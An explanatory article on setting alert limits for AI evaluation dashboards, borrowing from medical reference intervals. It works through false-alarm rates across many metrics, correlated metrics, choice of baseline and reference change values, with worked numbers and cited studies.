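# False alarms on AI evaluation dashboards: how often a healthy model is flagged, and how to set alert limits

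## Reference ranges in blood tests and flags on a model dashboard

An evaluation dashboard shows the team running an AI model many measurements of it at once, such as how many test problems it solves, how often it refuses a request, and how long it takes to answer. When a measurement leaves its normal range, the dashboard flags it and someone has to find out why. Some of these flags are false alarms, because measurements vary even when the model hasn't changed. Medical laboratories have had a similar problem for more than half a century. A routine blood test lists many results, each beside a range of normal values, and the usual method for setting that range leaves some healthy people outside it. A team can set dashboard limits the same way.

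### How a laboratory builds a reference interval

A complete blood count (CBC) is a group of tests on a single blood sample. It covers red cells, white cells, platelets and haemoglobin, along with figures such as the average size of a red cell, according to MedlinePlus' *Complete Blood Count (CBC)*. Doctors order it at routine checkups and to monitor infections, anaemia or blood cancers. One order often returns 16 or more results, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenPathology*.

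Laboratories interpret a count by comparing it with a reference interval, or reference range, which holds the central 95% of values in a healthy reference group. Timbrell (2024), in *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry*, traces the idea to Gräsbeck and Saris. Before the 1960s, each laboratory worked out its own "normal range" from a loosely defined group of people. At a congress in 1969, Gräsbeck and Saris proposed using properly selected healthy controls and taking the middle 95% of their results.

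To build an interval, a laboratory tests healthy people, usually at least 120, sorts the results, and cuts off the lowest and highest 2.5%. With 120 people, 114 results lie inside the interval and three beyond each end. A guideline recommends 120 because that number also lets a laboratory calculate a 90% confidence interval (a margin of error) around each limit. The margins are still wide because so few people fall beyond either limit, and Timbrell cites critics who consider 120 too few. Where results follow a bell curve, a laboratory can instead take the mean plus and minus about two standard deviations (the usual measure of spread), which covers nearly the same 95%. Many laboratories do neither. Doles, Mon and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretating Normal Values and Reference Ranges for Laboratory Tests*, write that testing 120 people from every relevant age, sex and ethnic group is impractical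 for each laboratory, and describe laboratories adopting ranges from textbooks and equipment makers.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2015), in *Complete Blood Count Reference Intervals for Healthy Han Chinese Adults*, started with 18,000 volunteers recruited by six hospitals and kept 4,642 for the final analysis. They excluded people for reasons including diagnosed disease, recent surgery, pregnancy, high blood pressure, smoking and an abnormal urine test. The central 95% of platelet counts ran from 127,000 to 350,000 per microlitre of blood, after the team set aside one city where counts were markedly lower. The team then tested the intervals on 309 new people who met the same standards. For each measurement, at least 95% of them fell inside the interval, and for platelets 97.4% did.

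By construction, about 5% of healthy people fall outside the interval on any one test, half below it and half above. This would still happen with a better instrument, because the laboratory sets its limits to exclude the outer 5%. Doles and colleagues identify this convention as an important cause of "abnormal" results in healthy people, and the chance of at least one such result grows with the number of tests. Timbrell finds no theory behind the choice of 95%; two standard deviations simply seemed far enough from the mean. Timbrell also discusses a proposal to move the limit out to the 99.9th percentile. This would nearly eliminate false abnormal results, but the limit would then depend on the extreme tail of the distribution, which a small reference group cannot estimate precisely.

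### What a result outside the interval means

From a reference interval a doctor can read how unusual a result would be in a healthy person. The probability that this patient is ill is a different quantity. Alpay, Higgins and Desai (2024), in *Some statistical theory for interpreting reference distributions*, set out the relation between the two with Bayes' theorem:

P(healthy | result) = P(result | healthy) × P(healthy) / P(result)

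The reference group supplies only the first factor on the right, the probability of the result given health. P(healthy) is the share of test-takers who are healthy. P(result) is how common the result is among everyone tested, so it depends on the results of ill people, whom the laboratory did not measure when it built the interval.

Suppose 1,000 people take a test, 100 of them are ill, and the illness pushes 60% of those who have it outside the interval. Then 60 ill people and 45 healthy ones (5% of 900) get an abnormal result, so someone with an abnormal result has a 57% chance of being ill. If only 10 of the 1,000 are ill, 6 ill people and about 50 healthy ones get an abnormal result, and the chance falls to 11%. If the illness doesn't affect the measurement at all, the doctor learns nothing about it from an abnormal result. A result inside the interval doesn't rule out illness either.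 *Reference ranges for clinical electrophysiology of vision*, a guide to eye tests, notes that the patient may have a disease that does not affect that measurement.

Doctors choose treatments using decision limits, which *What's in a number* (Gounden and Moodley, 2025) distinguishes from reference intervals by their link to the risk of a specific harm. For example, *Platelet Transfusion* (Metcalf, Nahirniak and colleagues, 2025), an international guideline that draws on 21 randomised trials and 13 observational studies, recommends a transfusion for non-bleeding chemotherapy patients when their platelet count drops below 10,000 per microlitre, less than a tenth of the lower reference limit that Wu and colleagues found. A chemotherapy patient with a count of 60,000 is therefore far outside the healthy range but gets no transfusion if not bleeding or facing a procedure. The limit is this low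 because randomised trials comparing a threshold of 10,000 with thresholds of 20,000 to 30,000 did not demonstrate an increase in major bleeding or deaths at the lower threshold, according to *Patient Blood Management for Platelet Transfusion* (Mingot-Castellano, Cardesa Cabrera and colleagues, 2026). The limit also depends on the situation. The guideline recommends 20,000 before a lumbar puncture and, on weaker evidence, 50,000 before major surgery.

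A decision limit takes more work to establish than a reference interval, because somebody has to follow patients and record the harm. Even then, the evidence can be limited. Gounden and Moodley write that the 1979 American blood-sugar criteria for diabetes rested on three relatively small studies, which followed people for three to eight years to see who developed diabetic eye damage. In 1997 an expert panel lowered the fasting limit from 7.8 to 7.0 millimoles per litre but kept the existing limit for a second blood-sugar test, partly because so many large studies had already used it. Alpay and colleagues argue that a threshold for action should ideally combine the probability of illness with the drawbacks and benefits of acting. A reference interval includes none of this information, because it is just the central 95% of healthy values.

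### What an evaluation dashboard shows

A metric is a number that a dashboard tracks. Some metrics come from tests, in which the team gives the model a set of questions or tasks and a grader scores the results. The grader may be a program that checks the answer or a second model that judges it. Other metrics come from logs of live use. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes using both sources for its coding agent, Claude Code, and warns that a team without tests cannot tell a real regression (a change for the worse) from noise.

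A small public example is MarginLab's tracker for Claude Code. According to the news item *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, it gave the agent 50 programming tasks a day and displayed the pass rate beside figures such as running time and the number of tool calls (actions the agent takes). Reading these figures together helps with diagnosis. If the pass rate falls while tool calls rise, the agent may be making repeated attempts at tasks it used to solve directly. If running time rises but the amount of text does not, the servers may be causing the delay.

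A larger dashboard, with 40 metrics and one reading of each per day, might have the following make-up (the numbers are an illustration).

| Group | Metrics | Example | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 14 | Share of coding tasks solved | Programs that check the model's answers to benchmark tasks |
| Safety | 10 | Share of harmful requests the model complies with | A judge model that reads replies to a set of harmful prompts |
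| Refusals | 6 | Share of harmless requests the model refuses | A judge model that reads replies to harmless prompts |
| Service | 10 | Median response time, cost per answer | Server logs |

All of these numbers can change from day to day while the model stays the same. One cause is that a language model usually picks each token, a small piece of text, at random from the likely candidates, so it may solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect with 60,000 attempts at the tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. The same system's pass rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they looked at. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting that is supposed to make the model always pick the most likely token. *Identical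 Runs, Different Results* (2026), a later study, reports that the runs in Bjarnason et al.'s experiment diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and that detecting a two-point gain took about nine runs, while detecting a one-point gain took 36.

The test questions are a further source of variation, because any benchmark is a finite sample of the questions a team could have asked. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score accordingly:

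total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Prediction variance arises because the model can give different answers to the same question, and data variance arises because the questions are a sample of those that could have been asked. When the model answers each question once and a grader marks each answer right or wrong, the two together give the score a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the accuracy and N is the number of questions. For a model that gets half of the 164 questions in the coding test HumanEval right, that is about 4 percentage points. Only prediction variance contributes to day-to-day variation on the dashboard if the team reuses the same questions every morning, but both contribute if it draws fresh questions or scores a sample of live conversations.

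A model acting as judge can also mark the same work differently on two occasions, though this need not be the larger source of variation. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, reports five runs of one mid-range model in an identical configuration. The model's quality index averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.94. About 60% of the variance came from a formal check of whether the agent had finished the task, and less came from the judge's scores. Of 32 test cases, 15 passed the check in all five runs, one failed in all five, and the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others.

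Serving conditions, finally, are the machines and software around the model. They affect response time, since a busy server answers more slowly, but they also affect scores. In Anthropic's internal experiments, reported in *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, the pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at the command line, differed by 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources. Those set-ups were the extremes, so a team that keeps its servers unchanged should see much less variation from day to day. Infrastructure can also change the test itself. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* mentions that OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models.

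### Alert limits, flags and false alarms

One metric in the ability group is the pass rate on 400 questions, which the team draws fresh each day. If the model solves 80% of such questions, then by the formula above its daily readings scatter around 80% with a standard deviation of 2 points. The team does not know these figures in advance, so it estimates them from past readings, which form the metric's baseline. The team must also decide which past readings belong in the baseline.

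The central 95% of the readings then runs from about 76.1% to 83.9%. If the team follows the laboratory's method, it uses these two values as its alert limits, and any reading outside them is a flag, whatever the cause. A model is healthy if its true behaviour has not got worse since the baseline. The dashboard will still flag a healthy model on about one reading in twenty, so the false-alarm rate, which is the probability of flagging a healthy model, is 5% per reading. The unit matters because the rate per reading can be very different from the rate per day or the rate for a whole dashboard.

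Sensitivity is the probability that the dashboard flags a real fault of a stated size. Suppose a faulty update lowers the true pass rate by 4 points, to 76%, and the scatter stays the same and follows a bell curve. About 52% of readings now fall below the lower limit, which makes this the sensitivity per reading. It is 17% for a 2-point fault and 98% for an 8-point fault. Wider limits make false alarms rarer but reduce sensitivity. With limits at the central 99.9% of healthy readings, the false-alarm rate drops to one reading in a thousand, and the sensitivity to the 4-point fault drops to about 10%.

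The team computed its limits from healthy readings alone, as a laboratory does, so the limits don't show whether a loss of 4 points is a material change, meaning one large enough to matter to users or to safety. The team would need evidence about harm to set a limit based on it.

A blood-test reference range is used to compare one person, usually on one occasion, with a group of other people, and a doctor who knows the patient's history and symptoms reads the result. A dashboard compares a model with its own past on 40 metrics every day, and a flag may reach an engineer who has little else to go on. How much of the laboratory's reasoning still applies, and what would a team have to change before relying on it?

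## How many flags a healthy model produces

Before relying on limits set the laboratory's way, a team needs to know how many flags to expect from a healthy model. The example dashboard has 40 metrics, each read once a day, with alert limits around the central 95% of its healthy values. Suppose for now that every limit is exactly right and the model stays healthy, so that every flag is a false alarm. The number of false alarms then depends on the number of metrics, m, and the false-alarm rate per reading, α.

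### The average day and the chance of a quiet one

If each of m metrics is read once a day and a healthy model's reading has a probability α of falling outside its limits, the dashboard averages mα false flags a day. With 40 metrics and an α of 5%, that is two a day. About half of them are on the favourable side, such as an unusually high pass rate or an unusually short response time. A team that keeps the same limits but flags only changes for the worse will therefore average about one false flag a day.

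The chance of at least one flag is harder to work out, because it depends on whether the metrics are independent, meaning that one metric's reading gives no information about another's. A single metric stays inside its limits with probability 1 − α. If the metrics are independent, these probabilities multiply, and all m stay inside with probability (1 − α)^m. So

P(at least one flag) = 1 − (1 − α)^m

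With 40 metrics and α = 5%, the probability of no flags is (1 − α)^m = 0.95^40, or about 0.13. The dashboard therefore shows at least one flag on about 87% of days when the model is healthy.

The same arithmetic applies to panels of medical tests. *The Determination and Interpretation of Reference Intervals for Multichannel Serum Chemistry Tests* (Mold, Aspy and colleagues, 1998) gives the formula for a panel of n tests and notes that the tests are not independent.

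Both quantities increase with the number of metrics and with α. Each cell below shows the average number of false flags per day, followed by the chance of at least one if the metrics are independent.

| Metrics | α = 5% | α = 1% | α = 0.27% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5; 40% | 0.1; 10% | 0.03; 3% |
| 20 | 1; 64% | 0.2; 18% | 0.05; 5% |
| 40 | 2; 87% | 0.4; 33% | 0.11; 10% |
| 100 | 5; 99% | 1; 63% | 0.27; 24% |
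| 200 | 10; over 99.9% | 2; 87% | 0.54; 42% |

Limits set three standard deviations either side of the mean give an α of 0.27% if readings follow a bell curve. The 40-metric dashboard then has a false flag on about one healthy day in ten. But lowering α also reduces sensitivity. For the pass rate on 400 questions, the 52% sensitivity to a 4-point fault drops to 28% when α is 1% and to 16% when it is 0.27%.

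When mα, the average number of false flags, is well below 1, the chance of at least one flag is close to mα, so halving α roughly halves the number of days with a false alarm. On a large dashboard with loose limits, that chance is near 100%, and the average is a better guide to the work involved. For example, going from 100 to 200 metrics at α = 5% hardly changes the chance of a flag, but it doubles the average number of flags to investigate from 5 to 10.

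*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) describes a public dashboard that tests 16 models on 11 suites of 5 to 12 short tasks, such as naming a bird from a photograph. Eleven of the models run every day. Three of those cannot read images and take only the four text suites, which leaves 100 suite scores a day. If the limits for each score enclosed the central 95% of a healthy model's scores, the dashboard would show about five false flags a day, and at least one on almost every day.

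Cummins-Mburu and colleagues set no such limits. They treat the daily fluctuations as a sign that models may both improve and degrade after release, but they don't estimate how much an unchanged model would fluctuate. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 swapped places in the ranking during the two weeks, but their averages were 73% and 72%, and a single task in a suite of ten is worth 0.9 of a point. In an earlier trial, GPT-5.6 Sol's score dipped two days before OpenAI announced changes to the model. A real change is plausible there, but the other swings could be chance.

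### Which daily counts are surprising

On a dashboard that shows a flag on 87% of healthy days, the presence of a flag tells the team very little. The number of flags could be more informative. If the metrics are independent, the probability of exactly k flags follows the binomial distribution:

P(k flags) = C(m, k) × α^k × (1 − α)^(m − k)

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to pick k metrics out of m. For the 40-metric dashboard, the formula gives no flags on 13% of healthy days, one on 27%, two on 28%, three on 19% and four on 9%. A day with four flags is not unusual, though that is twice the average. Five or more flags occur on about 5% of healthy days, six or more on 1.4% and seven or more on 0.3%.

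A team might therefore investigate the whole model whenever it sees five flags. This rule applies the 95% convention to the count of flags as well, and it raises a false alarm on about one healthy day in 21. Because the dashboard runs every day, the team will get a false alarm roughly every three weeks, and it has to allow for this when it chooses a limit.

The number of flags is also a crude summary. A serious fault that affects one metric adds at most one flag, and an increase from two flags to three would surprise nobody. A reading just past its limit counts the same as one far beyond it, whereas a joint test on all the metrics can account for the distance.

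### When metrics move together

Metrics on a real dashboard are unlikely to be independent, because they share machines, graders and questions. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues' dashboard counts any task that takes longer than five minutes as a failure, so a slow server could lengthen response times and lower the scores of several suites on the same day. If one judge model grades all 16 safety and refusal metrics on the 40-metric dashboard, a change in how strictly it grades would move many of them together.

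Differences in computing set-up can also shift many scores at once. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that the same model can give different answers depending on the hardware, the software and even the batch of requests in which a question is processed. This happens because computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order gives a slightly different total, and these rounding errors accumulate through the model. If a team moves its whole evaluation to other machines, every test score may shift a little that day, though not necessarily in the same direction.

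Correlation between metrics leaves the average number of flags at two a day, but it changes how the flags are spread over the days. The average stays the same because each metric still contributes 0.05 flags, and averages add up whether or not the metrics are related. *Variance of the number of false discoveries* (Owen, 2005) describes the same effect in genetic studies that test very many hypotheses at once, where the expected number of false discoveries is easy to obtain but dependence between the tests greatly affects the variance of that number. In the extreme case, a dashboard showing 40 copies of one metric has no flags on 95% of healthy days and 40 flags on the other 5%, which still averages two a day.

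For something between these extremes, statisticians often use a model with one shared influence, as *FWER Goes to Zero for Correlated Normal* (2021) does in its simulations:

X_i = θ + Z_i

X_i is the distance of metric i from its healthy mean, in standard deviations. θ, with variance ρ, is a disturbance that all metrics share on a given day. Z_i, with variance 1 − ρ, is metric i's own scatter. Any two metrics then have a correlation of ρ.

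Once θ is fixed, the remaining scatter is independent across metrics, and every metric has the same chance of a flag, p(θ). The chance of a day without flags is (1 − p(θ))^40, averaged over the values that θ can take. With ρ = 0.5, p(θ) is about 0.6% on a day with no shared disturbance (θ = 0), 4% when θ is one standard deviation from zero, and 22% when it is two. The average chance of a day without flags is 43%, so the chance of at least one flag is 57%, compared with 87% if the metrics were independent.

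| Flags in a day | Independent metrics | Correlation of 0.5 between every pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 43% |
| 1 to 4 | 82% | 44% |
| 5 to 9 | 5% | 9% |
| 10 or more | 0.002% | 4% |
| Average number | 2 | 2 |

With this correlation, the dashboard has more days with few or no flags, but also more days with many. Five or more flags occur on 13% of healthy days, compared with 5% if the metrics were independent. Ten or more occur about once in 23 healthy days, compared with about once a century. To keep the daily count's false-alarm rate near 5%, the team would have to raise its limit from five flags to nine.

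The correlation of 0.5 between every pair of metrics is an illustration. Real correlations will be high within some groups of metrics and low between others, and a team can estimate them from its own past readings. The direction of the effect is well established. Das and Bhandari (2020), in *Observation on F.W.E.R. and F.D.R. for correlated normal*, simulated a standard procedure that caps the chance of any false flag, and found that positive correlation pushed the actual chance well below the cap. Kluger and Owen (2021), in *A central limit theorem for the Benjamini-Hochberg false discovery proportion*, studied "bursty" behaviour, in which a method typically produces no false discoveries but occasionally produces a great many. In their analysis, burstiness was severe only when strong correlations linked many of the tests, including tests far apart in the sequence.

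The same pattern appears in measurements on healthy people. Cook, Iverson and Karr (2025), in *Cognitive weaknesses or impairments on the NIH toolbox cognition battery*, counted low scores among 1,269 children and teenagers with no reported condition likely to affect their thinking. Each took five tests of abilities such as memory, attention and processing speed. With the cut-off at the 25th percentile, about 23% of all scores were low. If the tests had been independent, 73% of the children would have had at least one low score and 1.1% would have had four or more. In fact, 62% had at least one, and 4.4% had four or more, which is four times the expected share.

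A burst of flags is a reason to investigate, since many real faults affect several metrics at once, but it does not prove that the model has a fault. A bad update and a slow server can both produce twelve flags in a morning, and the team cannot tell from the count which one caused them.

### Predicted and measured false alarms

This arithmetic takes α as given. A team chooses a nominal α when it sets its limits, but measurements from medicine and software show that the actual rate can be quite different.

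Mold and colleagues had results for 8,758 adults who each had 20 blood chemistry tests, through a screening offered to members of a state insurance plan in Oklahoma. At least one result was abnormal for 51% of them. The formula predicts 64% if each test has a 5% chance of an abnormal result. Only 4.0% of the results were abnormal, which explains part of the gap, since the formula gives 56% at that rate. Correlation between the tests may explain the rest.

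Even the 4.0% was an average across tests whose limits varied widely in strictness. For globulins, a group of blood proteins, the laboratory's range was 0.9 to 5.8 grams per decilitre, but the central 95% of the people tested fell between 2.4 and 4, so the test must have flagged almost no one. For the liver enzyme ALT, the laboratory's upper limit was 45 units per litre, but 2.5% of the people tested had values above 59, so the test flagged more than the conventional 2.5% as high.

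In a Dutch study, by contrast, the formula's estimate was too low. *Reasons for ordering laboratory tests and relationship with frequency of abnormal results* (2010) covers 1,621 primary-care patients who had 9.6 tests each on average. Among patients whose doctor ordered tests only to reassure them, 53.1% had at least one abnormal result, while the formula gives about 39% for 9.6 tests.

But these patients were not a healthy reference group. They had gone to a doctor, who ordered the tests for "reassurance" and recorded that reason before the results came back. Some may well have been ill, and others may have differed from the reference group in age or something else that affects the results. Of the tests ordered for reassurance, 13.4% came back abnormal, nearly three times the nominal 5%. At that rate, about 75% of these patients would have had an abnormal result if the tests were independent.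 The actual figure was 53.1%, which suggests that the abnormal results clustered in the same people. Most were also mild, since only 11.1% of the patients had a result beyond the study's wider "action limits" for marked abnormalities.

A team can check for false alarms by comparing a model with itself. In an A/A test, the team randomly splits data from one unchanged system into two groups and looks for differences between them. Every alarm is false because both groups come from the same system.

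*Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (Ren and Ahn, 2026) measured false alarms on a live business-analysis agent with 1,136 users. Ren and Ahn split the users into two halves 4,000 times and compared the halves on seven metrics, raising an alarm whenever a difference reached two standard errors. Seven independent metrics, each with the nominal false-alarm rate of 4.6%, would produce at least one false alarm in 28% of splits, but 98% of splits had at least one. Seven independent metrics would reach 98% only if each had a false-alarm rate of about 43%.

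The test's standard errors were much too small because it treated every conversation turn as independent. Turns from the same user resemble one another, and a few heavy users can shift a rate on their own. Ren and Ahn then calculated the standard errors by user and calibrated the thresholds on half of the splits. On the other half, the seven metrics together gave a false alarm 4.5% of the time. Any team can make the same mistake by computing limits for live-use metrics from the number of conversations without accounting for which users held them.

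Sample size can distort the rate as well. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested tools that compare incoming data with a reference set. On each of 30 simulated days, Singh drew a batch at random from the reference data itself, so nothing had drifted. One of the tools was the population stability index (PSI), which sorts values into bins and measures how far the share in each bin has moved:

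PSI = Σ (b_i − r_i) × ln(b_i / r_i)

Here r_i is the share of the reference data in bin i and b_i is the share of the new batch. Singh used ten bins and the usual cut-off of 0.2. With batches of 50 records, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days. Averaged over five repetitions, it raised an alarm on 29 days with batches of 100, 12.2 days with 150 and 1.6 days with 200. It raised no alarms with batches of 300 or more.

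Random scatter can explain much of this. With ten bins and a large reference set, the index averages roughly 9/n for a batch of size n when nothing has changed. That is 0.18 for a batch of 50, close to the cut-off of 0.2, and 0.045 for a batch of 200. Singh's data also had 14 features (columns such as age), each of which could exceed the cut-off by chance. The cut-off therefore has no fixed false-alarm rate, and a team that uses it without checking its batch size cannot know how many flags to expect.

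Other results in the paper are less reliable. Singh writes that a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests, substantially reduced false alarms from three other tools. But in the paper's tables, those tools have the same false-alarm counts with and without the correction at every batch size. Singh also gives the corrected threshold for 14 features as 0.007, which is the value for seven. It should be 0.05/14, or 0.0036.

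The uncorrected counts are odd too. Singh ran one of the three tools, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, at the 5% level. Over 30 days, it should give about 1.5 false alarms on a single feature, or about 15 if an alarm on any of 14 independent features counts. The tables show between 0 and 0.4, and Singh does not explain how the results for 14 features were combined into one daily alarm. The PSI figures do move in the direction the arithmetic predicts.

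Very wide limits don't guarantee a low false-alarm rate. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) tested a monitor on a small language model during further training, with thresholds 12 to 20 standard deviations from normal. If readings followed a bell curve around the right mean, a false alarm would be practically impossible. The researchers held out each of three healthy training runs in turn to test the monitor, and it raised a false alarm every time. The runs differed only in their random starting conditions, but readings varied more between runs than within any one run.

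## Deciding what is normal for a model

The monitor in the last example failed because its baseline came from other training runs. A team that sets alert limits must also decide what to compare a reading with. A medical laboratory compares a patient's result with results from healthy people. A team can compare a model's reading with readings from similar models, with the model's own past readings or with a fixed requirement, and a reading that is normal by one of these standards may be abnormal by another.

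### Three possible baselines

A group of comparable models is the nearest equivalent to a laboratory's healthy volunteers. It lets the team set limits on the day a new model launches, when the model has no past scores, and it can reveal a weakness that the model has always had. But the group has to resemble the model. On the dashboard that Cummins-Mburu and colleagues run, the average scores of models that can read images ranged from under 50% to 73%. Limits wide enough to include all of them would not flag the best model even if its score fell by 20 points. Scores also depend on the software around a model. Bjarnason and colleagues found that Devstral-2, a coding model, solved 63.5% of the problems in one agent framework (a program that gives a model its task and carries out its actions) and 34.9% in another.

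Medicine has a similar problem with subgroups. Alpay and colleagues give the example of creatine kinase, an enzyme that rises in muscular dystrophy but also after intense exercise, so an athlete is more likely than other people to get a false positive from a range for the general population. A laboratory can build a separate range for athletes, but k yes-or-no features divide people into 2^k groups, and each group has fewer people as k grows. A team that sorted models by five such features would have 32 groups and very few models in each.

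Comparing a model with its own past results avoids this problem, because any stable peculiarity affects the baseline and the new readings alike. AI Stupid Level's *Public Benchmark Methodology* (2026) takes this approach for a public tracker that tests models from many companies every hour. But past results show only what is usual for the model, so one that has always complied with too many harmful requests will stay inside its limits.

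A fixed requirement, such as solving at least 75% of the questions, is the counterpart of a doctor's decision limit. It doesn't move when the model declines slowly, and the team can apply it from the first day, but the team needs a good reason for choosing that number. The false-alarm rate depends on how far above the requirement the model normally scores. In the running example, the pass rate averages 80% with a standard deviation of 2 points, so it would fall below 75% on 0.6% of healthy days. With the same standard deviation, the false-alarm rate would be 7% for a model that averages 78% and 31% for one that averages 76%.

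A team can use more than one baseline. The model's own past results are the best guide to whether something has changed, and comparing the model with a requirement shows whether its current results are acceptable. Other models are useful as a control, because if several unrelated models get worse on the same morning, the cause is probably the test or the team's machines.

### A reference range that did not fit

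The wrong reference group can push the false-alarm rate far above 5%. *Associations between hematologic dynamics during pregnancy and obstetric complications* (Tozzo, Petherbridge and colleagues, 2026) compared blood counts from 37,709 uncomplicated pregnancies in Massachusetts with published ranges for each trimester. Only 30% of the pregnancies stayed within the published range throughout for MCH, the average amount of haemoglobin in a red cell. The figure was 52% for the concentration of haemoglobin in red cells, 74% for red cell size and 75% for red cell count.

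Each pregnancy had up to three blood counts, so even with correct 95% ranges, fewer than 95% of pregnancies would have had every reading in range. With three independent readings each, 86% would have, and more if the readings were correlated. Far fewer stayed within the MCH range. Anaemia, iron supplements and chronic illness did not explain the gap, and Tozzo and colleagues suggest that the small size of earlier studies may be part of the reason.

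The published ranges were for pregnancy, so the reference group seemed right, and the ranges fitted well for five of the nine measurements, including haemoglobin and platelets. A team that borrows limits from another team's dashboard could easily check a few metrics where the limits fit and miss the ones where they don't.

A patient's own results from early pregnancy would also have been a poor baseline without some knowledge of how healthy pregnancies develop. In 82% of uncomplicated pregnancies, haemoglobin fell between the first trimester and weeks 26 to 29 by more than it normally varies in healthy adults. A rise was unusual, and 11% of patients whose haemoglobin rose by more than 0.67 grams per decilitre gave birth early, compared with 5.5% of all patients. In 78% of those early births, haemoglobin at weeks 26 to 29 was within the reference interval, so comparing it with the patient's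 earlier result identified cases that the interval missed. However, about nine in ten patients with such a rise did not give birth early.

### The index of individuality

Laboratories have a measure of how well a group range suits individuals. It is called the index of individuality, and *Biological variation in the serum and urine kidney injury markers* credits the method to Harris:

II = CV_I / CV_G

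CV stands for coefficient of variation, the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. CV_I measures how much one healthy person's results vary over time, and CV_G measures how much healthy people differ from one another. When the index is low, CV_I is small relative to CV_G, so each person's results stay within a small part of the group's range. According to *Biological variation of immunological blood biomarkers in healthy individuals*, group ranges are poor at detecting unusual results when the index is below 0.6 and work well when it is above 1.4. Only two of the immune markers in that study had an index above 1.4.

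Blood counts are at the low end. *Hematologic setpoints are a stable and patient-specific deep phenotype* (Foy, Petherbridge and colleagues, 2023) studied adult outpatients over 20 years. A typical person's results varied only 30% to 70% as much as results varied between people, an index of roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Each person's results fluctuated around their own stable level, or set-point. The set-points for nine measurements together distinguished a typical healthy adult from 98% of the others.

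Suppose the index is 0.5, and both people's set-points and each person's readings follow bell curves. For someone whose set-point is in the middle of the group, each limit is 4.4 of that person's own standard deviations away. Healthy readings will almost never cross the limits, and even after a shift of three standard deviations, only about 8% of readings will. Someone whose set-point is higher than 97.5% of other people's will cross the upper limit on about a third of healthy readings. The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over people whose individual rates can differ this much.

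The same calculation is possible for models. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in one of their agent frameworks, each at two temperature settings, with ten runs per configuration. The six average scores ranged from 19.2% to 35.4%, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. Repeated runs of the same configuration had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. Dividing 1.6 by 7.3 gives an index of about 0.2, which strongly favours comparing a model with its own past scores rather than with a group range. These runs measured only the differences between repeated attempts, so including day-to-day variation would raise the index somewhat.

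### The reference change value

The simplest way to use a patient's own past is to compare two results. The reference change value (RCV) is the smallest difference that measurement error and healthy variation are unlikely to explain:

RCV = √2 × Z × √(CV_A² + CV_I²)

CV_A is the laboratory's measurement error. Z sets the false-alarm rate, with 1.96 giving 5% for changes in either direction. The √2 is there because both results vary. *Moving percentage of failed delta checks*, which credits the formula to Harris and Yasaka, applies it to creatinine, a waste product that doctors measure to check the kidneys. The laboratory's measurement error was 2.5%, the variation within a healthy person was 4.7%, and a Z of 2.58 kept the false-alarm rate to 1%:

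RCV = 1.414 × 2.58 × √(2.5² + 4.7²) = 19%

A 20% rise in a patient's creatinine, from 80 to 96 micromoles per litre, exceeds the reference change value (RCV) even if both results are inside the reference interval. A 12.5% rise, from 80 to 90, is within the RCV.

The ordinary formula sets the same percentage limit for rises and falls. *Models to estimate biological variation components and interpretation of serial results* describes a newer method that uses logarithms and sets unequal limits. It would suit response times, which can be several times longer than usual but never less than zero. For a response time that normally varies by 20%, the ordinary formula sets the limits at a 55% rise and a 55% fall, while the logarithmic method sets them at a 73% rise and a 42% fall.

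For the pass rate in the running example, the 95% limit for the difference between two daily readings is √2 × 1.96 × 2, or 5.5 points. A team can narrow this limit by comparing today's reading with the average of n earlier ones. This replaces √2 with √(1 + 1/n), because averaging reduces the error in the baseline. With 14 earlier readings the limit is 4.1 points, and with a very long baseline it approaches 3.9.

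The RCV also assumes that all healthy people vary equally, because the laboratory takes CV_I from a published study. *Physiological Rhythms and Biological Variation of Biomolecules* points out that people differ in their spread as well as their set-point, and describes personalised intervals that use both. Alpay and colleagues note that even with these intervals, two people can each be outside their own 95% interval without giving equal cause for concern. Similarly, a very steady metric on a dashboard may go outside its limits after a half-point change that no user would notice.

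### Variation within a run and between days

If the model's own past is the baseline, the team needs to know how much a healthy model varies. Two kinds of variation contribute to a daily reading:

variance of a daily reading = variance within a run + variance between days

Variation within a run is sampling error, which comes from the choice of questions and the randomness in the model's answers. Variation between days comes from anything that affects a whole day's readings, such as a busy server or a different batch of prompts. Alert limits that allow for only one of these sources will be too narrow.

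The formula √(p(1 − p)/N) gives the sampling error for fresh questions. For a test that reuses the same questions each day, the standard deviation is instead

√(Σ p_i(1 − p_i)) / N

where p_i is the model's chance of solving question i. Questions that the model always solves or always fails contribute nothing. Suppose that of 400 questions the model always solves 280, never solves 40 and solves the other 80 half the time. Its average is still 80%, but the standard deviation is 1.1 points, compared with 2 points for fresh questions. Limits designed for fresh questions would then flag only about one healthy reading in 2,000, and they would miss faults that narrower limits could catch.

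Real tests show a similar difference. Devstral-2 scored 63.5% on 500 problems. For that score, the formula for fresh questions gives a standard deviation of 2.2 points, but Bjarnason and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 1.1 points over ten runs on the same problems.

A model's normal daily variation also depends on how many suites are averaged into its score. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues saw the largest daily swings in two DeepSeek models, which took only the four text suites. With four suites in the average instead of 11, one task in a ten-task suite is worth 2.5 points instead of 0.9, so some of the extra variation may come from the smaller test.

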